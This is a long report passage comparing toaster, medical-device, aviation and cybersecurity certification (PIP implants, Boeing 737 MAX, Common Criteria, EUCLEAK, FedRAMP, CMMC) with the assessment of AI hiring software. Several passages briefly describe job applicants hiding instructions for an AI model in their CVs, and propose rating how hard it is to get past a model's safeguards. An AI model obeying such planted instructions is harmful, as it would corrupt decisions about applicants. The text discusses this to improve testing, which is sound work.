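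3. The company may put the mark only on toasters that match. If they stop matching, UL can withdraw permission to use it.
4. If the toasters start kitchen fires anyway, the company recalls them, using model numbers and production dates to identify the faulty ones. A government agency usually supervises the recall, because a private certifier can't order one.

The factory inspection checks that the toasters customers buy match the one that was tested. Without it, the company could pass the test with good insulation and then switch to a cheaper kind.

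### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold silicone breast implants around the world. EU law required a notified body to assess the implants before they went on sale, and PIP hired the German certification company TÜV Rheinland. TÜV Rheinland had to examine PIP's quality system and the file describing the implant's design, then check periodically that PIP was still following the system.

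Around 2000, PIP's managers decided to save money by filling some implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone that safety standards required. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen's *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach* describes how the company hid this. PIP kept its purchases of industrial silicone out of its business records and falsified invoices to make it look as if it had bought the expected amount of medical silicone. It used the two materials at random, so nobody could identify a bad batch.

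TÜV Rheinland carried out eight assessments at PIP's factory between 1998 and 2008. PIP knew about every visit in advance and passed every assessment. The auditors never inspected an implant or audited the company's business records. The documents they approved described an acceptable implant, but PIP was also making a different one.

Laboratory tests on a few implants would probably have exposed the fraud. If one implant in five contained industrial silicone and a laboratory could recognise the material, an inspector who picked 14 at random would have had a 96% chance of finding at least one bad implant. But PIP could have removed the bad implants from the stockroom before an announced visit, so the inspector would have needed to arrive without warning or get the implants from a clinic.

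French authorities learned of possible problems in 2009 and uncovered the fraud in 2010. By then hundreds of thousands of women had PIP implants. Many couldn't find out whether theirs came from PIP, because their countries had no adequate register. Even those who knew couldn't tell which silicone was inside until a surgeon removed the implants. Early studies found that PIP implants ruptured and leaked more often than others, and several health agencies advised women to have them removed.

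PIP went bankrupt, so some women sued TÜV Rheinland. One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, asked a German court for €40,000. She argued that TÜV Rheinland would have discovered the wrong silicone if it had inspected the delivery notes and invoices. But PIP had falsified invoices, so an auditor might not have discovered it without also asking the supplier of the medical silicone how much it had sold to PIP.

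The German courts first ruled against Schmitt. The appeal court reasoned that the assessment was meant to let the manufacturer sell its products, so TÜV Rheinland had not been acting in the patients' interests. Germany's highest civil court then asked the EU's top court what the law required of a notified body.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) held, contrary to the appeal court, that notified bodies take part in order to protect the people who end up with the devices. The judges found no general duty for notified bodies to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read business records. But a notified body with evidence that a device might not comply had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The judges left national law to determine when a notified body that failed in these duties would have to compensate patients.

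This ruling gave notified bodies room for judgement without letting them ignore warning signs. But an assessor who never examines the product is unlikely to find any, and so may never have to act. The EU's later Medical Devices Regulation partly fixed this by requiring an unannounced audit at least once every five years, including tests on a sample of devices. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, doesn't require unannounced audits in its own notified-body procedure.

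Testing AI software through an ordinary customer's account is the equivalent of getting an implant from a clinic. Veldkamp could give Norcert a careful version of its ranking software and run a cheaper one for customers. If Norcert sent the same applications to both versions and compared the rankings, it would have a good chance of noticing the difference.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs but lets some of the manufacturers' employees do much of the work on its behalf. Boeing had about 1,500 of these authorised representatives. Boeing paid their salaries while it developed the 737 MAX, but they were supposed to represent the FAA's interests.

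The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and their size and position made the plane less stable in certain conditions. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In October 2018 false readings from this sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea. In March 2019 a similar failure brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The crashes killed 346 people.

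The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that in 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before the 737 MAX was certified, it had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA office overseeing Boeing had about 45 employees, including 24 engineers. In a 2016 survey by Boeing, 39% of the representatives who responded said they perceived "undue pressure".

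The committee also found that important information about MCAS had stayed inside Boeing:

- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds. Four authorised representatives knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.
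- In 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might mean more certification work and pilot training. An authorised representative agreed.
- In 2015 an authorised representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor. Boeing delivered the aircraft with that weakness.
- In March 2016 Boeing managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA officials who agreed didn't learn about the redesign until after the first crash.

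The House report, written by the Democratic majority's staff, blames the FAA for "grossly insufficient oversight" and being too close to Boeing. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a more technical review by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, reached the milder conclusion that extensive delegation doesn't in itself compromise safety if the regulator stays adequately involved. It found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently, and that Boeing hadn't updated some of the certification documents as MCAS changed.

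The two reviews disagree less than their tone suggests. A regulator can delegate tests safely only if it understands the product well enough to know which results to question, and the FAA couldn't question a test it didn't know about.

The inquiries also found that Boeing and the FAA had largely followed the established process. Regulators first certified the 737 in 1967, and the MAX was its twelfth derivative. Under the FAA's rule for changed products, a manufacturer has to reassess only the changed parts of a design and whatever they affect. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that this worked for separate changes but did not adequately address their cumulative effects or how the new systems would interact with one another and with the pilots. Its members warned that as systems become more complex, an aircraft can comply with every rule and still be unsafe.

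In 2021 the Department of Transportation's inspector general also found that the structure of Boeing's delegated unit didn't ensure its staff were independent enough. The FAA accepted all 14 recommendations, but the one to update the rule on changed products is still open. According to Senate Commerce Committee staff, Boeing also inappropriately influenced tests for the MAX's return to service, which measured how quickly pilots in a simulator reacted to an MCAS failure.

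AI developers do most of their own safety testing too, and an outside assessor often has to rely on the results. To avoid the FAA's position, the assessor should be able to see every test, including abandoned ones, and talk to the people who ran them without a manager present. The 737's history also shows the risk of checking small updates only one at a time. If Veldkamp makes 12 changes and Norcert checks each one separately, Norcert should still test the whole system from time to time.

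### What happened when Europe tightened its rules

The EU adopted the Medical Devices Regulation in 2017, partly in response to the PIP scandal. It set stricter requirements for manufacturers and notified bodies, and every notified body needed a new designation. The number of bodies designated under the new rules therefore started at zero and took years to grow, as Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) shows. The applications and certificates in this table are running totals for Team-NB's members, who made up most of the designated bodies.

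| Year | Designated bodies | Applications received | Certificates issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 18 | 1,661 | 180 |
| 2021 | 25 | 4,666 | 892 |
| 2022 | 36 | 9,615 | 2,439 |
| 2023 | 42 | 14,539 | 4,873 |
| 2024 | 50 | 20,935 | 9,683 |
| 2025 | 52 | 25,978 | 13,953 |

The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026) gives a more complete count. By the end of February 2026, manufacturers had filed 32,898 applications and notified bodies had issued 18,010 certificates. The gap of almost 15,000 overstates the queue, because the applications include refused and withdrawn ones and requests to change existing certificates. One application can also lead to several certificates.

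Waiting times are easier to interpret. In Team-NB's survey, 70% of members said a new certificate took more than a year on average, including 48% who put it at 13 to 18 months. Waits were longer for manufacturers that needed approval of both their quality system and a product. IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*, a summary of a 2025 Commission survey, reports that 60% of notified bodies took 13 to 18 months for these cases and 29% took 19 to 24 months.

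The delays affected which devices companies sold. More than half of medical-device companies in the EU had cut their product range to cope with the complexity of the new rules, according to a study by the consultancy EY for the Commission, reported in RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates*. The EU also had to postpone deadlines for older devices, in some cases until the end of 2028.

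Manufacturers also contributed to the delays. In the Commission's survey, they accounted for 58% of the time on average, and incomplete applications were the most common reason for refusal. Hiring more assessors would therefore have shortened only part of the wait. The workforce is now shrinking. Team-NB's members had 8% fewer employees doing assessments in 2025 than a year before, and 21% fewer contractors.

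In May 2026 the Commission adopted uniform rules for these assessments in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/977* (2026). According to I3CGlobal's *EU MDR & IVDR Update*, a page from a regulatory consultancy, a notified body that has signed a contract now has at most 120 days for the quality system audit, 90 days for the technical documentation and 20 days to decide and issue the certificate. If the steps follow one another, the maximum is 230 days, or about seven and a half months.

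But notified bodies accounted for only 42% of the time in the Commission's survey. That is about five and a half to seven and a half months of a 13- to 18-month wait, so a typical body may already meet the new limits. Most manufacturers will probably notice little difference, but the rules should help those whose notified body is unusually slow.

The PIP breast implant scandal showed that the old rules were too weak, so the EU had good reason to tighten them. Its mistake was to make assessors requalify while manufacturers were rewriting their files, and to set a deadline that didn't depend on how many assessors were ready. Team-NB expects the same problem under the AI Act. The Act's transition for medical-device notified bodies should help, and so would delaying the duty to use an assessor until enough have qualified.

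### How well each feature fits AI

Toasters have several features that make product certification work. AI built into a product for one purpose, such as software for finding fractures in X-rays, shares many of these features, but a general-purpose model, such as the language model inside Veldkamp's software, shares far fewer.

| Feature | Toaster | AI that reads X-rays | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|
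| Stable design | Fixed until the next model | Can stay fixed between approved versions | Often changes, sometimes without notice |
| Known ways of failing | Mostly fire, shock and burns | Missed fractures, false alarms, unfamiliar scanners | A long list that grows with new uses and abilities |
| Sampling | Toasters from the production line | X-rays from the hospitals that will use it | No agreed set of inputs to draw from |
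| Recall | Slow, and many owners never respond | An update, or a return to the older version | Fast on the developer's servers, impossible for downloaded copies |
| Incident data | Fires leave evidence | A later scan can reveal a mistake | Many users never notice or report the harm |
| Defined use | Toasting bread | A stated body part and type of patient | Almost anything a user asks for |

When customers hold a copy of AI software, they can check that it matches the certified version more easily than they could with a toaster. Norcert could publish a hash of the certified X-ray software, which is a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. A hospital could calculate the hash of its own copy and confirm that the two match. Such a check would have been very useful for implants, where patients needed surgery to find out what they had. But it doesn't help customers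 who use a model through the developer's servers, because they have no file to check.

The tests in a toaster standard reflect decades of experience with fires. Engineers can build a similar list of tests for X-ray software from its past errors, such as tests on images from an older scanner or of a child's bones. For a general-purpose model, they would have to anticipate uses that nobody has thought of yet. This is hard even for a much simpler system. MCAS, the flight control software on the 737 MAX, had a single function, and Boeing still made wrong assumptions about how pilots would respond to it.

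UL tests toasters taken from the production line because two toasters of the same model can differ. Copies of an AI system can be identical, so testing one copy can be enough, but the inputs vary. For the X-ray software, an assessor can collect images from hospitals like those that will use it and estimate the error rate. No comparable collection represents everything that people ask a general-purpose model. An assessor can still measure how often the model gives dangerous advice about medicines, for example, but can't infer much from the result about its legal advice.

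Recalls are easier for AI that runs on the developer's servers than for physical products. A developer can restore an older version for every customer within hours, while owners of a faulty toaster may keep using it for years. The developer can't do this with models that people have downloaded, and it can't undo decisions that the faulty version has already affected. Someone also has to decide that the evidence is serious enough to justify a recall. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered changes to the Boeing 737 MAX's flight manual but let the aircraft keep flying. It grounded the MAX only after a second crash, by which time China, the EU and Canada had already done so.

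Good incident data would have to include how a crew solved a problem, as a near-accident the day before the Lion Air crash shows. MCAS pushed the same plane's nose down on its previous flight. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, recognised the problem and told the crew to flip two switches that cut power to the system. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but didn't mention the switches, so the next crew didn't know what had saved the plane.

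AI incident reports need the same kind of detail, including the version, the settings and whatever stopped the harm. Users can supply some of this if they keep records. Suppose Veldkamp discovers in March that version 4.3 has been marking down nurses who took parental leave. If the hospital has stored the version number with every ranking, it can find the affected applicants and reconsider them. Otherwise, it would have trouble tracing them, much like countries without implant registers. Errors in X-ray software are also easier to discover because doctors often learn later whether a patient had a fracture, whereas someone who follows bad advice from a chatbot may never find out that it was bad.

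A general-purpose model is hard to certify as a finished product, mainly because it has no defined use. However, UL also assesses components, such as motors and power supplies, that manufacturers build into other products. It lists the conditions under which a component is acceptable, and the maker of the finished product must meet them. A fan manufacturer can rely on the tests of the motor but still has to show that the fan is safe.

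General-purpose models could have component assessments too. For example, an assessor might report how well a model resists hidden instructions in documents, and state the model version, the filter settings and the limits on the tools it can use. Veldkamp could rely on those results as long as it kept to the same conditions, and Norcert could spend its time testing how the finished software ranks nurses.

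## What carries over from cybersecurity certification

Security certification is the closest precedent for certifying AI because both deal with products that face deliberate attacks and keep changing after release. A firewall's maker, unlike a toaster's, has to assume that strangers are trying to break in, and has to send out an update whenever somebody finds a way. Similarly, job applicants can hide instructions for an AI model in their CVs, and the model may change every few weeks. Security certification has a mixed record, and about 80 demanding evaluations missed the same flaw.

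### Common Criteria step by step

The Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408) is the main international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. A certificate can decide whether a government may buy a firewall or an operating system. Patel (2026) writes in *SoK* that an evaluation usually takes months to years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. Patel, who used to do evaluations at an American laboratory, also describes the common ways they go wrong.

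The certification of a security chip from the German manufacturer Infineon illustrates the steps. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI in German, unrelated to the British standards company) certified the chip in 2021. The details in the table come from the office's public report, BSI (2021).

| Step | What happens | The Infineon chip |
|---|---|---|
| Protection profile | A group writes security requirements for a whole category of products | A 2014 profile for security chips |
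| Security target | The manufacturer lists what its product does, which threats it resists and under what conditions | Among other things, the chip keeps its secret keys confidential while it uses them |
| Evaluation level | The manufacturer chooses how closely evaluators will look, from EAL 1 to EAL 7 | EAL 6, with one addition |
| Laboratory | An approved laboratory reviews the design, tests the product and attacks it | TÜV Informationstechnik |
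| National certificate | A national scheme reviews the laboratory's work and decides | The German office, on 23 November 2021, for five years |
| Mutual recognition | Other countries accept the certificate | In full under a European agreement, but only up to EAL 2 under the worldwide one |

The protection profile may be the most useful step for buyers, because it fixes the requirements before anyone applies, and competing products have to meet the same ones. Manufacturers can still influence the profile heavily. The trade association Eurosmart issued the 2026 profiles for security chips with sponsorship from four large companies, including Infineon, according to Eurosmart's *BSI-CC-PP-0084-V2-2026 and BSI-CC-PP-0125-2026* (2026).

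The later steps depend on the security target, because evaluators examine the product only against this document. A manufacturer can therefore leave a popular feature out of it and still get a certificate. The manufacturer can also declare that another product will handle a function such as checking passwords, and then nobody tests that function. Patel warns that enough of these exceptions can leave an evaluation with little substance.

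Mutual recognition of cybersecurity certificates is limited. More than 30 countries belong to the worldwide recognition arrangement, but those outside the European agreement only have to treat Infineon's EAL 6 certificate as if it were EAL 2.

### What a higher level means

An EAL measures how thoroughly evaluators examined the manufacturer's claims, which can be modest. Suppose one firewall is certified at EAL 4 for keeping an accurate log, and another at EAL 2 for blocking attacks. Evaluators examined the first more thoroughly, but the second may protect a hospital better.

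*sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) mentions a version of Windows with an EAL 4 certificate. Its evaluation assumed a well-managed group of users who weren't hostile, an assumption that doesn't hold on the internet. Attackers can also be more inventive than evaluators. Patel recalls a certified card PIN entry device that researchers defeated by cutting a small hole in the case and hooking a paperclip onto a line inside.

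The American scheme no longer uses the levels. Every product in a category must now match the same profile exactly, which makes products easier to compare but removes the option of a deeper examination. These evaluations include a vulnerability analysis, though it is probably less demanding than buyers expect when they read "penetration testing." Evaluators search public sources for known flaws and test whatever they find, assuming an attacker with limited time and standard equipment.

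Janovsky and colleagues used software to compare the records of 5,356 certificates for certified products with the US government's database of known vulnerabilities. The software found at least one vulnerability for 362 of them, or about 7%. That is a minimum, because it could match only 684 of the certificates to a product in the database. More than half of those 684 had a vulnerability, but that figure would overstate the rate for certified products in general, since products often enter the database because somebody has found a flaw in them.

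About 41% of the vulnerabilities were already public on the day of certification. In one case, the manufacturer did not fix three of these until three years later.

The researchers also measured whether products certified at higher levels had fewer or milder vulnerabilities, using a rank correlation, where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one. They found almost no relation with the number of vulnerabilities (−0.02), but products at higher levels tended to have less severe ones on average (−0.28). The extra scrutiny may have caused this, or companies that pay for a high level may also engineer their products more carefully. The study left smart cards and their chips out of this comparison because that industry rarely reports flaws to the database.

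### Europe's successor scheme

Since February 2025, the EU has been replacing its members' national Common Criteria schemes with a single scheme, EUCC. *Comparing certificates*, from Janovsky and colleagues' public catalogue sec-certs, already includes a certificate number issued by the French cybersecurity agency under the new scheme.

EUCC keeps the standard and the laboratories but changes the certification rules. It has two assurance levels, "substantial" and "high". An accredited private body can issue certificates at the "substantial" level, but "high" requires a national authority or a body that the authority has approved. "High" covers three of the five grades of vulnerability analysis, so two products with that label may have been tested against attackers of very different skill. Buyers can tell them apart by the vulnerability analysis grade on the certificate.

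The more useful change for AI covers the period after certification. The holder of an EUCC certificate must watch for new vulnerabilities, analyse their effect on the certified product and report to the certification body. The scheme also provides a way to approve security patches. Under the older system, a customer often had to choose between installing a patch, which took the product outside its certificate, and keeping a certified version with a known vulnerability.

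### The EUCLEAK flaw

*EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) describes a way to copy the secret keys from Infineon's security chips and demonstrates it on a YubiKey, a small device that people plug into a computer to prove who they are when they log in.

The device proves this by signing a message. Its chip holds a private key, *d*, and picks a fresh secret number, *k*, for each signature. It then calculates

*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *rd*) mod *N*

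where *h* comes from the message and *r* from *k*. Everyone can know *s*, *h*, *r* and *N*. Anyone who also learns *k* for a single signature can rearrange the formula and get the private key:

*d* = *r*⁻¹(*sk* − *h*) mod *N*

Infineon's chip leaked information about *k* while calculating *k*⁻¹, because the steps took slightly different times for different numbers. Infineon had tried to prevent this by first multiplying *k* by a random number, but that number was too short. Roche opened the device, held an electromagnetic probe over the chip for a few minutes and recovered the key on a computer about a day later.

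The attack needs physical access, expensive equipment and considerable skill, and the attacker has to repeat the recording for each account. Roche therefore advises people to keep using the affected devices, because using one is still much safer than using none.

Roche estimates that the flaw had existed for 14 years and that about 80 evaluations had missed it, all at the two highest grades of vulnerability analysis. If each evaluation had had an independent 5% chance of finding it, the chance of all 80 missing it would have been 0.95⁸⁰, or less than 2%. Either each evaluation's chance was much lower than 5% or the evaluations shared blind spots. The first is plausible because Roche knew of no earlier attack of this kind, and the second because laboratories reuse results. According to the German office's 2021 report, its evaluation reused results from one in 2019.

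The laboratories also had better access than Roche, who notes that they can read the source code during an evaluation. Roche worked from outside, on and off for more than two years, and started by finding a similar chip on a card that let outsiders run their own programs. Deep access is valuable, but AI schemes also need outsiders who can spend a long time on an odd idea that isn't in any test plan.

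### What the certificates had claimed

Buyers may have read too much into the certificates, but that is not the full explanation. The German office's 2021 certificate covered one version in specified configurations, confirmed the security claims only as of the certification date, and was "not an endorsement" of the product. The office recommended regular reassessment, for example every year, because attack methods improve.

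But Infineon's claims included keeping keys confidential during this type of calculation, and the office reported that penetration tests had confirmed resistance to attackers with "high attack potential". The 2021 evaluation had concentrated on the cryptographic software and used improved penetration tests. Roche suspects that every Infineon chip using this software is vulnerable, including the one in the table, although Infineon neither confirmed nor denied it. If he is right, the certificate was wrong about something it explicitly covered. The mistake would be forgivable if the evaluators followed the best methods of the time, as they may well have.

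Roche told Infineon and the French and German authorities about the flaw in April 2024, more than four months before publishing it. Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, switched to its own software in May, but customers can't update the devices they already own. According to heise online's *EUCLEAK*, the German office later issued three new certificates for Infineon chips with corrected software and was still analysing other products.

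In November 2024 the office recertified another chip on Roche's list. BSI (2024) describes a "scope reduction", under which the certificate no longer covers this kind of signature if the customer orders the oldest version of the software. The office didn't name EUCLEAK as the reason. The chip kept its EAL 6 rating, so a buyer who compared only ratings would have seen no change.

### Two American schemes for government buyers

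The US government runs two large security schemes that depend on private assessors. FedRAMP covers cloud services for federal agencies. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) covers companies that handle sensitive information for the defence department, now called the Department of War.

| | FedRAMP | CMMC |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves assessors | The accreditation body A2LA accredits them and FedRAMP recognises them | The Cyber AB, a private body working with the department |
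| Number of assessors | A few dozen | 103 |
| Who needs an assessment | Cloud providers that want federal customers | Perhaps 100,000 contractors at level 2 |
| Main change in 2026 | New rules and a faster route, in June | Suspension of mandatory outside assessment, in July |

FedRAMP has the stricter control over assessors. According to FedRAMP (2026), it accepts work only from firms it has recognised, those firms must keep their A2LA accreditation, and a firm whose recognition is revoked twice can never regain it. An AI scheme could easily copy the ban after two revocations. The assessment work is fairly concentrated, though. One firm, Schellman, has assessed more than 200 cloud services, and says in *FedRAMP's Biggest Modernization in a Decade Opens New Doors* (2026) that it is the only assessor to have done so.

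Until recently a cloud provider also needed a federal agency to sponsor it, which kept many out. On the new 20x route, it can apply to FedRAMP directly. According to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026), FedRAMP opened this route to providers generally in June 2026, after a pilot, and wants evidence that is "clearer, more measurable, and more reusable". Its guidance for assessors favours configuration data and automated checks of every item over samples, but also tells them to question the provider's engineers and test their explanations. Assessors are allowed to offer advice that improves security, which Norcert couldn't do for its ISO/IEC 42001 clients.

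The new rules also replaced FedRAMP's three impact levels with four classes, A to D. Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP Compliance 2026* describes the classes as reflecting the scope and depth of the assessment material, not the overall quality of the security. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes them as the level of security the service provides. If specialist lawyers can read a grade as a measure of security, ordinary buyers of AI will too.

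No good public figures exist for what FedRAMP assessments cost. Congress asked for them in a 2022 law, and FedRAMP has proposed requiring providers to report their spending, according to Mondaq's *FedRAMP Issues Final Proposed Changes to Cloud Authorization Process*.

CMMC is an example of a government setting one deadline for a huge number of companies. From 10 November 2026, many new contracts would have required an outside assessment. In its 2024 rule, the US Defense Department estimated the cost for a small company at about $105,000 over three years, not counting the security improvements themselves. By one estimate in ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, only about 1% of the contractors that needed level 2 certification had it.

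Companies in the field disagree about why. CyberSheath, which helps contractors prepare, blamed a shortage of assessors and reported waits of six to nine months when there were 83 assessors. In an interview with ExecutiveGov, Redspin, an assessor, disputed that waits were long. *CMMC Bottleneck*, by ISI, which also sells compliance help, reports that assessors completed 125 certifications in one February but had capacity for 1,496. By that account, most contractors weren't ready. Incomplete applications held up European medical devices in a similar way.

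Both explanations are probably right, for different periods. At the start, the number of certifications was limited by how few contractors were ready. But if all 100,000 had been ready, assessors working at full capacity would have needed five and a half years to assess them. Certificates last three years, so the assessors could never have kept more than about 54,000 companies certified at once.

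On 13 July 2026 the Department of War suspended the outside assessments and began a full review, but still required contractors to assess themselves. The Small Business Administration welcomed the decision, citing the "costly bureaucratic burdens" on small contractors (SBA 2026). Companies that had already paid for an assessment had a certificate that most of their competitors no longer needed. A government that plans to require AI assessments should first estimate how many can be done each year, and begin with the riskiest systems.

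### SOC 2 reports

A SOC 2 report contains an accountant's opinion on a company's controls for security and, if the company chooses, for availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. It is not a certificate, though software companies often advertise that they are "SOC 2 certified". The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria. A type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months.

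The company describes its own system and picks the controls it thinks meet the criteria. The accountant tests them and reports the exceptions. A customer can therefore learn more from a type 2 report than from an ISO certificate, for example that 3 of 25 former employees still had working passwords. But the company normally shares the report only under a confidentiality agreement, and many customers just ask whether it has one.

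A reader of such a report has to trust that the accountant did the tests. In May 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced a settlement with the accounting firm BF Borgers, whose work appeared in more than 1,500 company filings. The SEC found that its staff had copied working papers from earlier audits, changed the dates and passed them off as new. The papers recorded planning meetings that had never happened. The firm agreed to pay $12 million, and the SEC permanently barred it from work on company filings.

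These were audits of company accounts rather than SOC 2 reports, and BF Borgers was registered with the PCAOB, the regulator of auditors. The PCAOB doesn't inspect SOC 2 work, and oversight of it relies mainly on accountants reviewing one another, so the same fraud would probably be easier to hide there. An AI scheme could make such fraud harder to hide by requiring Norcert to keep the raw outputs of every test, along with the time and software version. The scheme owner could then compare files from different clients and years to look for copies, and rerun a few of the tests.

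### No notified bodies for the Cyber Resilience Act

The shortage of assessors is happening again in 2026 under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. The Act covers nearly all products with digital parts, and most manufacturers can assess their own products. Makers of some "important" products, such as password managers, can do so only if they fully apply harmonised standards or a certification scheme. Makers of a second group of products, which includes firewalls, must get an outside assessment.

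The Cyber Resilience Act's (CRA) rules on notified bodies took effect on 11 June 2026, but the European Commission's database listed no notified body for the Act. It still listed none on 8 September, according to the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu in *On 11 June 2026, the CRA's Rules on Notified Bodies* (2026). Article 35 of the European Union's *CRA regulation* (2024) requires member states to "strive to ensure" that there are enough notified bodies by 11 December 2026. European co-operation for Accreditation (EA) had expected enough to be operating before then, according to its notice *Workshop on the EU Cyber Resilience Act*.

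A state can't finish designating assessors under the Cyber Resilience Act before the designation rules apply, so an empty list in the first months isn't a failure in itself. The Act's main duties start on 11 December 2027, which leaves some time. But the AI Act's rules for biometric systems start nine days earlier. A company that makes a face-recognition camera could need an outside assessment under both laws in the same month, and the assessors will be recruiting from the same small group of people who understand software security.

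### What AI schemes could adopt

Protection profiles would suit AI products with a narrow purpose. A profile for hiring software could fix the measure of age bias, the threshold and the test method, so that Veldkamp and its competitors all had to meet the same requirements. Job applicants and employers should help write it, because otherwise vendors would probably sponsor the work themselves, as chipmakers did for the chip profiles.

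Graded levels are useful as long as buyers understand that they grade how rigorously the product was examined. The AI Assurance Levels already grade rigor. Each grade should appear beside the claim it applies to, such as "resists hidden instructions in CVs: moderate assurance", because a grade on its own looks like a score for the product.

Common Criteria evaluators also rate attacks by adding up points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment each one requires. AI testers could use the same method to rate ways of getting past a model's safeguards. A trick that a beginner can copy from a website in five minutes would score very low, and one that takes three experts a month would score high. Testers would need to revise the points regularly, because AI tools can quickly make a difficult attack easy.

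Vulnerability disclosure carries over with few changes. The German office requires certificate holders to tell it immediately about new vulnerabilities, and an AI scheme could require the same for newly discovered attacks. Roche's timetable of warning privately first and publishing a few months later is also reasonable to follow. An AI developer can often respond faster than a chip maker, but it may be harder to show that retraining has fixed the problem.

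The scheme would also need a record of which components each product contains. Janovsky and colleagues describe what happened after researchers found ROCA, an earlier flaw in Infineon chips. A memo to EU governments in June 2017 named two affected products. Estonia's identity cards used a different certified chip with the same faulty software. Its government learned of the problem only in early September, shortly before an election in which people could vote online with those cards. If a language model were found to have a hidden fault, a public list of the certified products built on it would spare Veldkamp's customers a similar delay.

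Patel also suggests that a certified product should have a command that lets its administrator check whether it is still in the configuration that the laboratory tested. AI schemes could easily use this idea. Veldkamp's software could show its version, language model and settings beside those on the certificate, so the hospital would see at once when they no longer matched.

The core of a Common Criteria evaluation is harder to transfer because it assumes a specification. If a manufacturer lists 12 encryption methods, an evaluator can try each one and discover that the product supports only nine. The highest levels also require a precise mathematical description of parts of the design. Nobody can write such a list or description for what a language model has learned. Patel considers it an open question what a security requirement for a machine-learning component should assert, let alone how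 to test it.

But much of an AI product is ordinary software, and its maker can specify that part. Norcert could work through the requirements one at a time, testing Veldkamp's login system, its logs and the filter that removes dates of birth before applications reach the model. It would still have to judge the rankings from samples, since nobody can write down the correct order for every possible group of nurses.
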